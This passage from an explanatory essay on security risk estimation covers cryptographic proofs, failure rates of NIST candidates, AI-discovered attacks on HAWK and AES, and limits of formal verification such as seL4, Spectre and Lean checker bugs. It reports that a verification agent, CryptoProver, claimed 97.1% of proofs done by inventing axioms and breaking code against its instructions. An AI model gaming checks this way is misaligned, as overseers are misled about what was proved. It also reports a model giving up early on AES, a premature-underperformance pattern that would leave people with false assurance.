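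The older studies can't fill this gap. Rescorla considered that someone might discover a new class of flaw, find many examples and soon use up the easy ones, but had too little data to analyse each class separately. Rescorla's argument against routine bug-hunting is mainly about new examples of known classes, and he accepts that research into new classes may well be worthwhile. To keep their data points independent, Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws reported within a few days of each other as one. If the discovery of a new class led people to report twenty flaws in a week, those could therefore appear in the data as a single flaw.

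Bug records can still help the signing-server team estimate one risk on its list, a bug in the signing software. Ozment and Schechter counted 6.6 reported flaws per million lines of new or altered code in OpenBSD. At that density, signing software with 100,000 lines of code would have about 0.7 flaws. Shi and colleagues found that Firefox had almost ten times OpenBSD's density, which would mean six or seven flaws. The base rate depends heavily on the reference class, and the flaws found in 2026 suggest that both figures are too low, because they include only what earlier searchers found.

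Most of these flaws would not let anyone steal the key, and an attacker would still have to get a malicious file onto a machine with no network connection. The team can estimate both factors and revise its 0.1% estimate for the listed channels. The flaw density doesn't help estimate the risk of attacks like Kocher's, which recovered keys from software that was computing the right answers.

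## How does cryptography allow for unknown attacks?

None of the signing-server team's twelve channels covers the mathematics of the signatures. Every customer's computer holds a public key, a number it uses to check that an update is genuine. Anyone who could calculate the secret signing key from the public key could forge updates without going near the locked room. The team left this channel out because it trusts the signature scheme, which cryptographers have studied for years. Cryptographers can't list every calculation an attacker might try either, so they have developed methods that don't require listing them.

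### Powers instead of techniques

A cryptographer begins by stating what an attacker can see and do, how much computing the attacker can use and what counts as success. These terms are usually written as a game between the attacker and a challenger who holds the key. In a typical game for signatures, the attacker can ask for signatures on any messages and wins by producing a valid signature on a new one. In a typical game for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and has to guess which it was. A scheme is secure if no attacker within the computing limit has more than a negligible advantage. This definition restricts the attacker's access and computing but not the attacker's methods, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

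The budget is usually enormous. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) quotes the one NIST set when it asked for new schemes that would resist quantum computers. Breaking a scheme had to take at least as much work as finding an AES-128 key by trial and error. AES is the standard cipher, and its 128-bit version has 2^128 possible keys. A billion machines each trying a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all.

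To show that a scheme meets a definition of security, cryptographers look for a proof that covers every possible attacking program, because nobody can test them all.

### A toy reduction

A security reduction is a proof that, within a defined model, breaking a scheme would also solve a problem believed to be hard. A simple example comes from a scheme that computer scientist Michael Rabin published in 1979.

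The receiver picks two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. To send a message m, which is a number smaller than n, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n:

c = m² mod n.

The receiver can easily find the square roots of c using p and q. There are usually four roots, so a practical scheme needs a rule for telling which one was the message. This toy version leaves that rule out.

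Suppose an attacker has a program that finds a square root of any c without knowing p and q. Someone who wants to factor n can then pick a random number r, square it and give the program r² mod n. The program returns a number s with the same square, so

(r − s)(r + s) is a multiple of pq.

The four square roots form two pairs, r and −r, and s and −s. The program receives only the square, which is the same for both pairs, so half the time it will return a root from the pair that doesn't contain r. Then p divides one of r − s and r + s, and q divides the other. The greatest common divisor of r − s and n is therefore p or q, and a computer can find it almost instantly.

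With n = 77 and r = 10, the program receives 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. The square roots of 23 are 10, 67, 32 and 45. If the program returns 45, the difference from r is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, one of the primes. If it returns 10 or 67, the attempt fails and must be repeated with a new r. The chance of 20 failures in a row is about one in a million.

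The argument works for any program that finds square roots, whatever method it uses. If nobody can factor n within the budget, nobody can recover random messages within it either, even with a technique that hasn't been invented yet. For this part of the risk, the team has to estimate the chance that someone can factor n instead of the number of unimagined techniques. Mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

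If factoring turned out to be easy, the proof would still be valid but worthless. The proof also covers only random messages. If an attacker suspects that the message is either "buy" or "sell", they can square both and see which result matches c, without factoring anything. Security in the game with two chosen messages rules out this attack, and a scheme can achieve it only if it adds randomness to each encryption.

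The result is worse if the attacker has one more power. Suppose the receiver's machine returns a square root modulo n of any number sent to it. The attacker picks r, sends r², gets back s, and has a 50% chance of factoring n. These are the same steps as in the proof, with the receiver's machine in place of the hypothetical program. Kocher's timing attack also uses a power that the model left out.

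The proof can also contain a mistake or prove very little. Bernstein points out that "X is as secure as X" is technically a reduction. He also finds no good data on whether schemes with reductions fail less often. One paper he discusses recommends reductions based on a few anecdotes, and another collects failures of "provably secure" schemes without counting failures of other schemes. So a reduction narrows the question, but no record exists that would let the team estimate how much it lowers the risk.

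### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is an old cipher whose security doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve. The sender and receiver share a secret key, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender adds each bit of the message to the matching bit of the key, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and the receiver adds the key again to recover the message.

For an n-bit message, any ciphertext could have come from any message, using exactly one of the 2^n equally likely keys. The chance of seeing a particular ciphertext c is therefore 2^−n whatever the message m was, and Bayes' rule gives

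P(m | c) = P(m).

The attacker knows exactly as much about the message's contents after seeing the ciphertext as before. Neither unlimited computing power nor a new method of attack helps, because the ciphertext contains no information about those contents.

This is the strongest protection cryptography can offer against unimagined techniques, but it still assumes that the key is truly random and that nobody steals it or uses it twice. If a sender encrypts two messages with the same key, adding the ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two messages. Soviet agencies reused some pads in the 1940s, so American codebreakers could read parts of their messages. An attacker can also change a message without reading it, since flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message.

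The signing server can't use anything like a one-time pad. Customers need a public test to check whether a signature is valid, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passed. All public-key signatures therefore rely on a limit to what attackers can compute.

### Open attack and margins

Cryptographers trust ciphers such as AES mainly because many people have tried to break them and failed. There is no proof that breaking these ciphers is at least as hard as solving a famous hard problem. Failed attacks are good evidence of security only if the designers have published everything except the key. NIST has run open competitions on this principle since the late 1990s, in which researchers submit designs and attack one another's to see which survive several rounds.

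Designers also leave a margin for unknown attacks. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure that margin. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) reports that the best published attacks take about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, which leaves a margin of three rounds. It also lists the most rounds that a published attack reaches for several other ciphers, and their margins differ widely.

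| Cipher | Total rounds | Rounds attacked | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha | 20 | 7 | 65% |
| Katan-32 | 254 | 124 | 51% |
| Skinny-64/64 | 32 | 17 | 47% |
| Speck-32/64 | 22 | 14 | 36% |
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 30% |
| Simon-32/64 | 32 | 23 | 28% |
| Present-80 | 31 | 29 | 6% |

All of these attacks need too much computing to carry out, so even Present-80 remains unbroken in practice. A margin has the same purpose as the allowance Benjamin and colleagues proposed for spacecraft, but it is a distance from the best known attack, with no probability attached. To turn that distance into a probability, the team would need to know how often attacks improve by that much.

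Margins work well against gradual progress. If someone finds an attack on a 128-bit cipher that is 1,000 times faster than trying every key, about 118 bits of security remain. An attack that halves the exponent is much more serious, since it cuts 2^128 steps to 2^64. A few attacks are so fast that no reasonable margin would have helped. SIKE, a key-exchange scheme, had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition when researchers broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

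### How often reviewed designs fail

SIKE was one of 69 complete submissions that NIST published in 2017 for its post-quantum competition. Bernstein counted how many of them researchers had broken by November 2023.

| Group | Designs | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
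| Unbroken but not selected | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Bernstein calls a design broken if somebody has publicly shown that, at the smallest size its designers proposed, the security it promised is easier to defeat than AES-128. Some breaks were narrow. EMBLEM, for example, fell short of AES-128 by an estimated 7 bits. But researchers actually demonstrated attacks on 19 of the 33, including one that found a secret key for the signature scheme Rainbow in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

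Bernstein counted a design as safe whenever the evidence was unclear. He repeatedly warns that the true failure rates could be much higher, because a design that nobody has broken may still be breakable. A competition that eliminates broken designs will always seem to have a perfect record when it makes its selection. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round only a few weeks before researchers broke it.

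The first round of review removed many bad designs, but a quarter of the designs that survived failed within about the next five years. That is about 6% a year if the failure rate was steady. A team that adopted one of these designs right after the first round would have exceeded the directors' 1% limit through this channel alone.

NIST chose worse than random selection would have. It kept 10 of the 12 designs that later failed and only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculates that random selection would produce a result this bad less than 1% of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs that were also less secure, or that selected designs may have attracted more attackers. If the second explanation is right, the failure rate among rejected designs was only 10% partly because fewer people tried to break them.

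The calculation also treats the failures as independent, but Bernstein admits they weren't. One line of attack broke four related designs and another broke two, so the 10 failures among NIST's selections came from about six separate discoveries. This is another example of common-cause failure, and it makes the percentages less certain than they would be if the designs had failed independently.

The tally leaves out attacks outside the model, such as those that exploit timing or bugs in particular programs. It measures how often cryptographers misjudged the mathematics, which is the part they had defined most carefully.

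### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

Bernstein's figures reflect searches for attacks done almost entirely by people. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes the results of adding Claude Mythos Preview to the search.

HAWK, a signature scheme in the third round of a later NIST competition, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depended on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack a scheme like HAWK, but they hadn't settled whether anyone could efficiently find one in HAWK's lattice.

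Several copies of the model found an attack by working together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but another worked out how to use it, and the two eventually agreed. An Anthropic researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in lattices, supervised the project and gave mostly organisational advice. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

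For HAWK-256, a small challenge size, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At a million of these operations a second, the time needed fell from about 585,000 years to about three days. Larger sizes remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have to double the size of its keys to regain its intended strength, which would weaken one of its main attractions, its small size.

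Experts had partly anticipated HAWK's weakness. They had identified the possible route and proved where it would lead, but they hadn't answered one specific question. In Benjamin and colleagues' terms, the risk was underappreciated. That makes the two years of review look less reassuring, because reviewers could have found the problem without a new branch of mathematics.

The same project improved an attack on seven-round AES. Earlier attacks involved guessing one of 256 values and looking up each guess in a huge table. The model devised a fingerprint that was the same for every guess, so the attacker could skip the guessing. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster (about 8 to 10 bits), but it still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. It doesn't affect full AES, which keeps its three-round margin.

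At first the model wouldn't attempt it. In early runs it reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its instructions to search for new ideas. Over the next three days it tried to pursue simple attacks and switch to another cipher, and the researcher sent three short messages telling it to keep looking for something hard and worth publishing. It found the fingerprint about three days later.

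If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it could truthfully have reported that an advanced model had examined AES and found no better attack. A reader might have taken this as evidence that AES was secure, even though the model had hardly searched. Finding an attack and confirming it can also take very different amounts of work. The model took a week to produce the AES attack, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident in it because nobody can run it. The model's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, was much easier to check because it recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. It needs fewer than 2^30 messages, while the best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages.

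### A test across 191 tasks

The results on HAWK and AES are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so they can't show how often such searches succeed. Fluri and colleagues provide a better measure. They gave five AI models 191 tasks, most of them based on designs that had entered NIST competitions without winning. For each task, a model had to write a program that won one of the standard security games. The researchers then ran the program again with fresh random keys to check whether the claimed attack worked.

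The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 designs that people already knew how to break in practice. Some of these attacks may have been memorized from published papers, although the researchers checked the models' working and often found a different attack from the known one. The other 142 designs had no published practical attack. Individual models broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength, or about 4% to 8%, and between 24 and 61 of the researchers' weakened versions.

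The weakened versions are poorer evidence, because weakening a design sometimes introduced a mistake that the models could exploit. Some breaks of full-strength designs also relied on weak programs that resulted from gaps in a specification. But two models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating data, using the same two queries. The flaw was in the design itself, and the researchers know of no earlier report of it.

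One of those two models also found an attack that exposed an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme from the post-quantum competition. A reader who trusted that proof would have thought KINDI resisted every attack within the proof's security model, including attacks nobody had imagined. Bernstein had counted KINDI as unbroken. If the new attack meets his definition of a break, his count of broken designs rises to 34 of all 69 and 13 of the 48 that survived the first round.

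### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The problem affects working systems as well as candidates. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. They didn't name the affected schemes or publish their methods, but they moved up their plans to replace their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

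Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same change. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA wanted them to look for all elliptic curves except two large ones. Many signature and key-exchange schemes are based on elliptic curves. Valsorda infers that the common 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought, while 384-bit curves and RSA may be adequate temporarily. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this.

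If Valsorda is right, security margins mattered. The best published attacks take about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit curve and 2^192 for a 384-bit one. A new method that halved both exponents, as happened with HAWK, would reduce these to 2^64 and 2^96. A rich attacker could manage 2^64 steps but not 2^96. According to SMBlog, the continued approval of RSA is a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring, though another possibility is that somebody has proved factoring hard.

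The lattice problems behind the new standards have had a similar examination. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published by a group of outside cryptographers on 30 November, assesses a quantum attack that Anthropic found on the kind of lattice the standards use. The number of operations the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as one of the lattice's dimensions increases. At the sizes in use, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, so older attacks are still better. The assessment also mentions separate work that attacks such lattices using OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorists had relied on as an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Any reduction that depended on that assumption is still a correct proof, but it no longer guarantees any security.

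### What the old failure rates are worth now

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their findings as part of the normal process, in which "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) likewise argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. HAWK supports this view, since NIST holds competitions to find weaknesses before anyone depends on a design, and the attack on HAWK came in time.

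The December weaknesses are harder to call a success. They were in schemes that people were already using, and years of open review had missed them. Human experts had accurately reported what they could find, but many people assumed that they had found everything there was. The same thing happened with Firefox, where bug reports came in at a slow, steady rate until a different searcher started looking.

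Open review still works, but the failure rates from before 2026 are out of date as forecasts. Bernstein presented his 25% and 36% as lower limits, and they are best read that way. Nobody can yet replace them with better figures. "Two years against 60 hours" compares calendar time, and no one recorded how many hours experts had spent on HAWK or how many of those went into the symmetry that mattered. The benchmark's 4% to 8% probably overstates the rate for standards, because most of the designs it tested lost their competitions, and understates what a determined attacker could do, because its budgets were modest.

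Failed searches by strong models could eventually provide better evidence. Anthropic said it had found no improved attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and CIRG treats the lack of progress against less structured lattices as meaningful support for their security. The group asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. After the model's first response to AES, this seems like the minimum a reader needs. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and exact timelines for the December findings. That is sensible while people still depend on the weak schemes, but it means outsiders can't work out how much searching the findings took.

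The signing-server team should add a thirteenth channel, in which somebody calculates the signing key from the public key. If the server uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, the team might once have given this channel a probability close to zero because of the curve's long record without a practical break. That record no longer justifies such a low estimate. Moving to one of the new standards would address the known weakness, and CIRG also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. People have reviewed the new standards for less time, but the standards have survived at least some searching by the models that found the December weaknesses, which probably matters more for a forecast about next year's attackers.

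## What does a formal proof leave open?

A sound signature scheme doesn't help if the program that computes the signatures has a bug that gives away the key. To rule out such bugs, the signing-server team could use formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a model of the system meets a written specification. Unlike a fuzzer, which tries only some of the possible inputs, a proof covers every input the model allows, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

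### Every input of a model

A program can remove the sign from a whole number x by returning −x if x is less than zero and x otherwise. Its specification requires that the result is never negative. The proof has two cases. If x is less than zero, the program returns −x, which is greater than zero. Otherwise it returns x, which is already zero or more. These cases cover every whole number, so nobody has to guess which values an attacker might choose.

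On a real computer the program can still fail. Computers often store whole numbers in 32 bits, which gives a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, and on most processors negating it gives the same negative number back. The proof is correct for ideal whole numbers, which have no such limits, but it doesn't cover the numbers the machine uses. An attacker who knew this could send the lowest number straight away.

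The specification can also be wrong. A program that always returns 0 meets this one. The proof may also depend on a false assumption, for example that some other program filters out the lowest number first. And the software that checks the proof may have a bug and accept a step that doesn't follow.

Suppose a proof rules out a certain kind of breach as long as the conditions A1 to Ak all hold. A breach then requires at least one of them to be false, so

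P(breach) ≤ P(A1 false) + … + P(Ak false).

The conditions must include that the specification forbids what the directors fear and that the checker works. This sum has no separate term for unlisted channels, because an attack that nobody listed can succeed only if one of the conditions is false. Kocher's timing attack, for instance, violates the condition that an attacker sees only the program's outputs. A security reduction similarly replaces all unknown techniques with one hard problem.

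The team still has to estimate the probability that each condition fails, and some conditions are very broad. For example, "the hardware behaves as the model describes" can fail in many ways that nobody has named. If a condition is already known to be false, its probability of failure is 100% and the bound is useless. The team then has to estimate how likely an attacker is to exploit the difference between the condition and the real system.

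### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is the microkernel seL4, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the original proof took 11 person-years of work, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C code.

That proof established that the C code does what the specification says and nothing more. On some processors, a further proof covers the binary code the machine runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that, if the system is set up correctly, the specification stops programs from changing each other's data, blocking each other's access to resources or learning each other's secrets.

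seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works and nobody has tampered with it, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. For the secrecy proof they also assume that their model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can flow. They add, "We know this not to be the case."

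seL4 reports no functional defects in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Those 15 years are much better evidence than the signing server's ten quiet ones, because people ran hundreds of tests for each change and the proof gives an independent reason to expect no failures.

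The assumptions have been less reliable. In July, seL4 (2026) announced a release that fixed two security flaws affecting verified versions of the kernel. Both were in code that the proof assumed to be correct. One let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. It was in every earlier version, and the developers rated it critical. The other could let one virtual machine corrupt a register value belonging to another. Heiser had written in March that seL4 could not crash unless the proof's assumptions or the hardware failed. The theorem remained true, but anyone who had assigned zero probability to a false assumption would have been wrong.

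### Spectre

In January 2018 Kocher and other researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a way processors save time. A processor often guesses which way a program will branch before it knows, runs ahead and discards the results if it guessed wrong.

Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a table before reading from it. An attacker sends valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then sends one far outside the table. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte at that position and uses its value to choose which entry to read from a second table. When the check fails, the processor discards both results, but the entry stays in the cache, a small and fast memory. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 possible entries. The fastest one corresponds to the secret byte.

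The program never returns the secret, so it meets its specification, and a proof of this is still valid. Heiser explains that the official descriptions of processors deliberately leave out timing. A proof based on such a description can't rule out a timing leak, whether or not anyone has discovered one.

The seL4 developers published their secrecy proof in 2013 and listed timing leaks as an exception, five years before Spectre. The attacks made that exception far more serious because they let attackers read memory that correct programs were supposed to protect. Someone using the sum above would have known that the condition was false but might have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with it. Engineers have since designed "time protection" for seL4 to remove such channels. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on one step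 needed to verify it, proving that the C code uses only the memory addresses it is supposed to.

### Where the bugs are

Verified programs other than seL4 have also failed mostly outside the parts that were proved. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several servers must keep copies of the same data consistent even when messages are lost or machines crash. They searched the proved protocols for more than eight months and found no bugs, although similar unverified systems have many. They found 16 bugs in the rest of the software.

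| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A repeated message could make a server carry out a request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for them that detected 13 of the 16 bugs, so ordinary testing can lower the probability that some of the conditions are false. They studied three research prototypes and looked less closely at operating systems and hardware, where more bad assumptions may have gone unnoticed.

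Compiler tests gave a similar result. In 2011 Yang and colleagues generated random C programs with Csmith, compiled them with different compilers and compared the results. CompCert, which has a correctness proof, was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could not find errors that produced wrong code. In the passage that seL4 quotes, they say they had used "about six CPU-years" looking for such errors. Earlier they had found bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover.

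In 2026 AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that did no compression, and it doesn't cover a damaged or malicious file that the compressor would never produce.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent's attack on lean-zip with 16 fuzzers, which ran it about 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside it. The first was in the unverified file reader, which did not check the data size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file could make it request 2^64 − 1 bytes of memory. The second was in the software that runs Lean programs, which every program written in Lean depended on. It added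 24 bytes to the request for its own records, and the total wrapped around to 23, so it set aside only 23 bytes for a block that could be vastly larger.

### Two proofs with a gap between them

A system can be insecure even when the proofs about its separate parts are all correct. WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi, begins with a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that nobody had published an attack on the handshake in over a decade, apart from password guessing.

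After the third message, the device installs the key and sets a packet counter to its starting value. It combines the key and the counter to encrypt each packet with a different stream of random-looking bits. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. Many devices responded by reinstalling the same key and resetting the counter. An attacker could trigger this by blocking the fourth message, and the device would then encrypt new packets with bits it had already used, as Soviet agencies did when they reused their one-time pads. According to KRACK Attacks, the attacker could in general decrypt anything the victim sent.

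The attacker never learned the key, so the handshake proof was still true. The encryption proof was also true, but it required that no counter value be used twice with the same key, and nobody had proved that the handshake met this requirement. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) asks how the attack was possible despite a formal proof, and this gap is a large part of the answer. Researchers later spent about 12 person-months building a model that included both parts and the effects of a repeated counter. By then they knew from the attack what the model had to include. The model reproduced the attack when the repairs were left out, and the researchers could prove the device's keys secure once the repairs were added.

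### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

A verified cryptographic library provides some recent evidence on how often specifications are wrong. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes HACL\*, whose code is in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications they had been proving the code against. Users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The specification errors give a rough base rate of one every four or five years for a large library written by specialists. This rate counts only the errors somebody noticed, and an error in a specification doesn't always create a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit.

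Bhargavan also helps develop libcrux, a newer library that includes ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. On 12 February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) appeared the same day and described three such bugs.

One error was in a step that expands a compressed number y by multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2^d and rounding. A programmer rounds a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor, here 2^(d−1), before dividing and rounding down. The specification added 1,664, which would be right for dividing by 3,329. With d = 10 and y = 1, the correct calculation is 3,841 / 1,024, which rounds down to 3, but the specification's is 4,993 / 1,024, which rounds down to 4. The actual program used the correct formula, so a completed proof attempt should have failed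 and exposed the mistake. But the project's build was set to accept that part of the proof without checking it, and the error stayed in the specification from August 2024.

Another of the three was a proof step that wrongly stated that numbers as large as 4,095 fit in a single bit. The default settings skipped slow proofs, and Symbolic Software found no automated check that ran them. But the project's status page listed the module as fully verified.

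Symbolic Software was in a bitter public dispute with the developers, but it published the code and line numbers, so others can check the errors. The errors didn't make the running code wrong, which may explain how Bhargavan's statement could be true despite the three bugs. The unchecked proofs are still a serious problem for a safety case, because a reader would have lowered the estimated risk based on evidence that didn't exist.

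Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine was a message counter that could overflow and restart from zero, the same basic mistake behind the Wi-Fi attack. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, also found differences between Rust programs and the translated versions that the proofs cover.

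Proofs catch real mistakes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports finding a bug in a Rust version of Microsoft's SymCrypt library that produced a few wrong bytes when a program requested output in several pieces, as two post-quantum standards do. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by testing.

### When the checker is wrong

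A proof checker that accepts one contradiction will accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example from Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of Lean's functions returns part of a text. When the requested part started far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, and then Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A careful reader could have spotted the trick, since Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one about the compiler.

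Other flaws were in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. In July Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this flaw, but a researcher wrote a proof that exploited both the Lean flaw and an unrelated bug in nanoda. In August Lean (2026) fixed another flaw that let a false proof past both checkers. The same release fixed a flaw that an OpenAI researcher had found using the company's internal models, and for which an OpenAI agent had written two exploits.

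The seL4 developers, who use a different proof assistant, consider a checker error very unlikely and advise people to worry about the other assumptions first. This is sensible for proofs written in good faith, because an honest mistake would go undetected only if it happened to trigger a bug in the checker. It is less reassuring when whoever writes the proof is looking for such a bug. A second checker helps, but a safety case shouldn't multiply the two error rates as if the checkers failed independently.

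### Combining a proof with a tested system

Engineers can sometimes use a proof even when they aren't sure it covers everything. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. Its developers had to show that it would fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

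Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system like the secondary one "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be free of any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Because the two systems may not fail independently, Littlewood and Rushby don't multiply their failure rates. They multiply one failure rate by a different kind of probability. Let pA be the chance that the complex system A fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and pB the probability that the simple system B is not perfect. The reactor is unprotected only if both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

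P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect is fixed by its design and doesn't vary between occasions. If pA, the chance that A fails on a random occasion, is known, learning that B has a flaw doesn't change it. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB, the chance that B has a flaw, is 1 in 100, the chance that both fail on a random occasion is at most 1 in 100,000.

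Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, and the assessor's doubts about them may be connected. Suppose the engineers were equally likely to be careful or careless. With careful engineers, pA is 0.01% and pB is 1%, and with careless ones they are 0.19% and 19%. The averages are 0.1% and 10%, which multiply to 1 in 10,000. But multiplying pA by pB in each case and then averaging the results gives about 1.8 in 10,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out that the original formula does not solve this problem.

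A shared mistake matters more. Let c be the probability of an error that defeats both systems, such as a hazard that nobody told either design team about. If the formula holds otherwise, the bound becomes

c + (1 − c) × pA × pB.

If c is 0.1%, the 1 in 100,000 rises to about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from c. An unimagined cause belongs in c, so anyone using the formula still has to estimate its probability.

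The formula also relies on occasions arising at random. An attacker who finds an input that defeats A will use it every time, so pA becomes 1 and the bound is pB. The company could put a small verified program in front of its signing software, but against a capable attacker it should assume that this program has to provide all the protection.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the 11 person-years spent on seL4 were a strong reason not to verify most software. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean* that the AI that wrote and proved lean-zip had no special training for theorem proving. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that CryptoProver, a similar system for cryptographic libraries, produced a full functional verification in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99. These jobs differ too much from seL4 for an exact comparison, but many companies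 could afford a proof at that price.

People gave CryptoProver the top-level specifications and a library of facts to trust, and the price doesn't include their work. An early version reported finishing 97.1% of the proofs for one library, but an audit found that 11 of them relied on axioms the system had invented and another five broke neighbouring parts of the code. The instructions had forbidden such cheating, but no program enforced them. The researchers then added automatic checks and hid the existing proofs from the system.

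The library in that early test, curve25519-dalek, also shows that a correct proof may offer little protection if the specification is out of date. It implements an elliptic curve of roughly the size that Valsorda infers is broken or badly weakened. A perfect proof would show that the code computes the right points on the curve, which would remain true even if someone could calculate every user's secret key.

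The signing-server team could probably afford to verify its signing software now. A proof would greatly reduce the risk from a bug in that software, which is one of the team's thirteen channels, but would not affect the risk from a bribed operator. It would cover an attacker's measurements of power consumption only if someone had thought to include them in the model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

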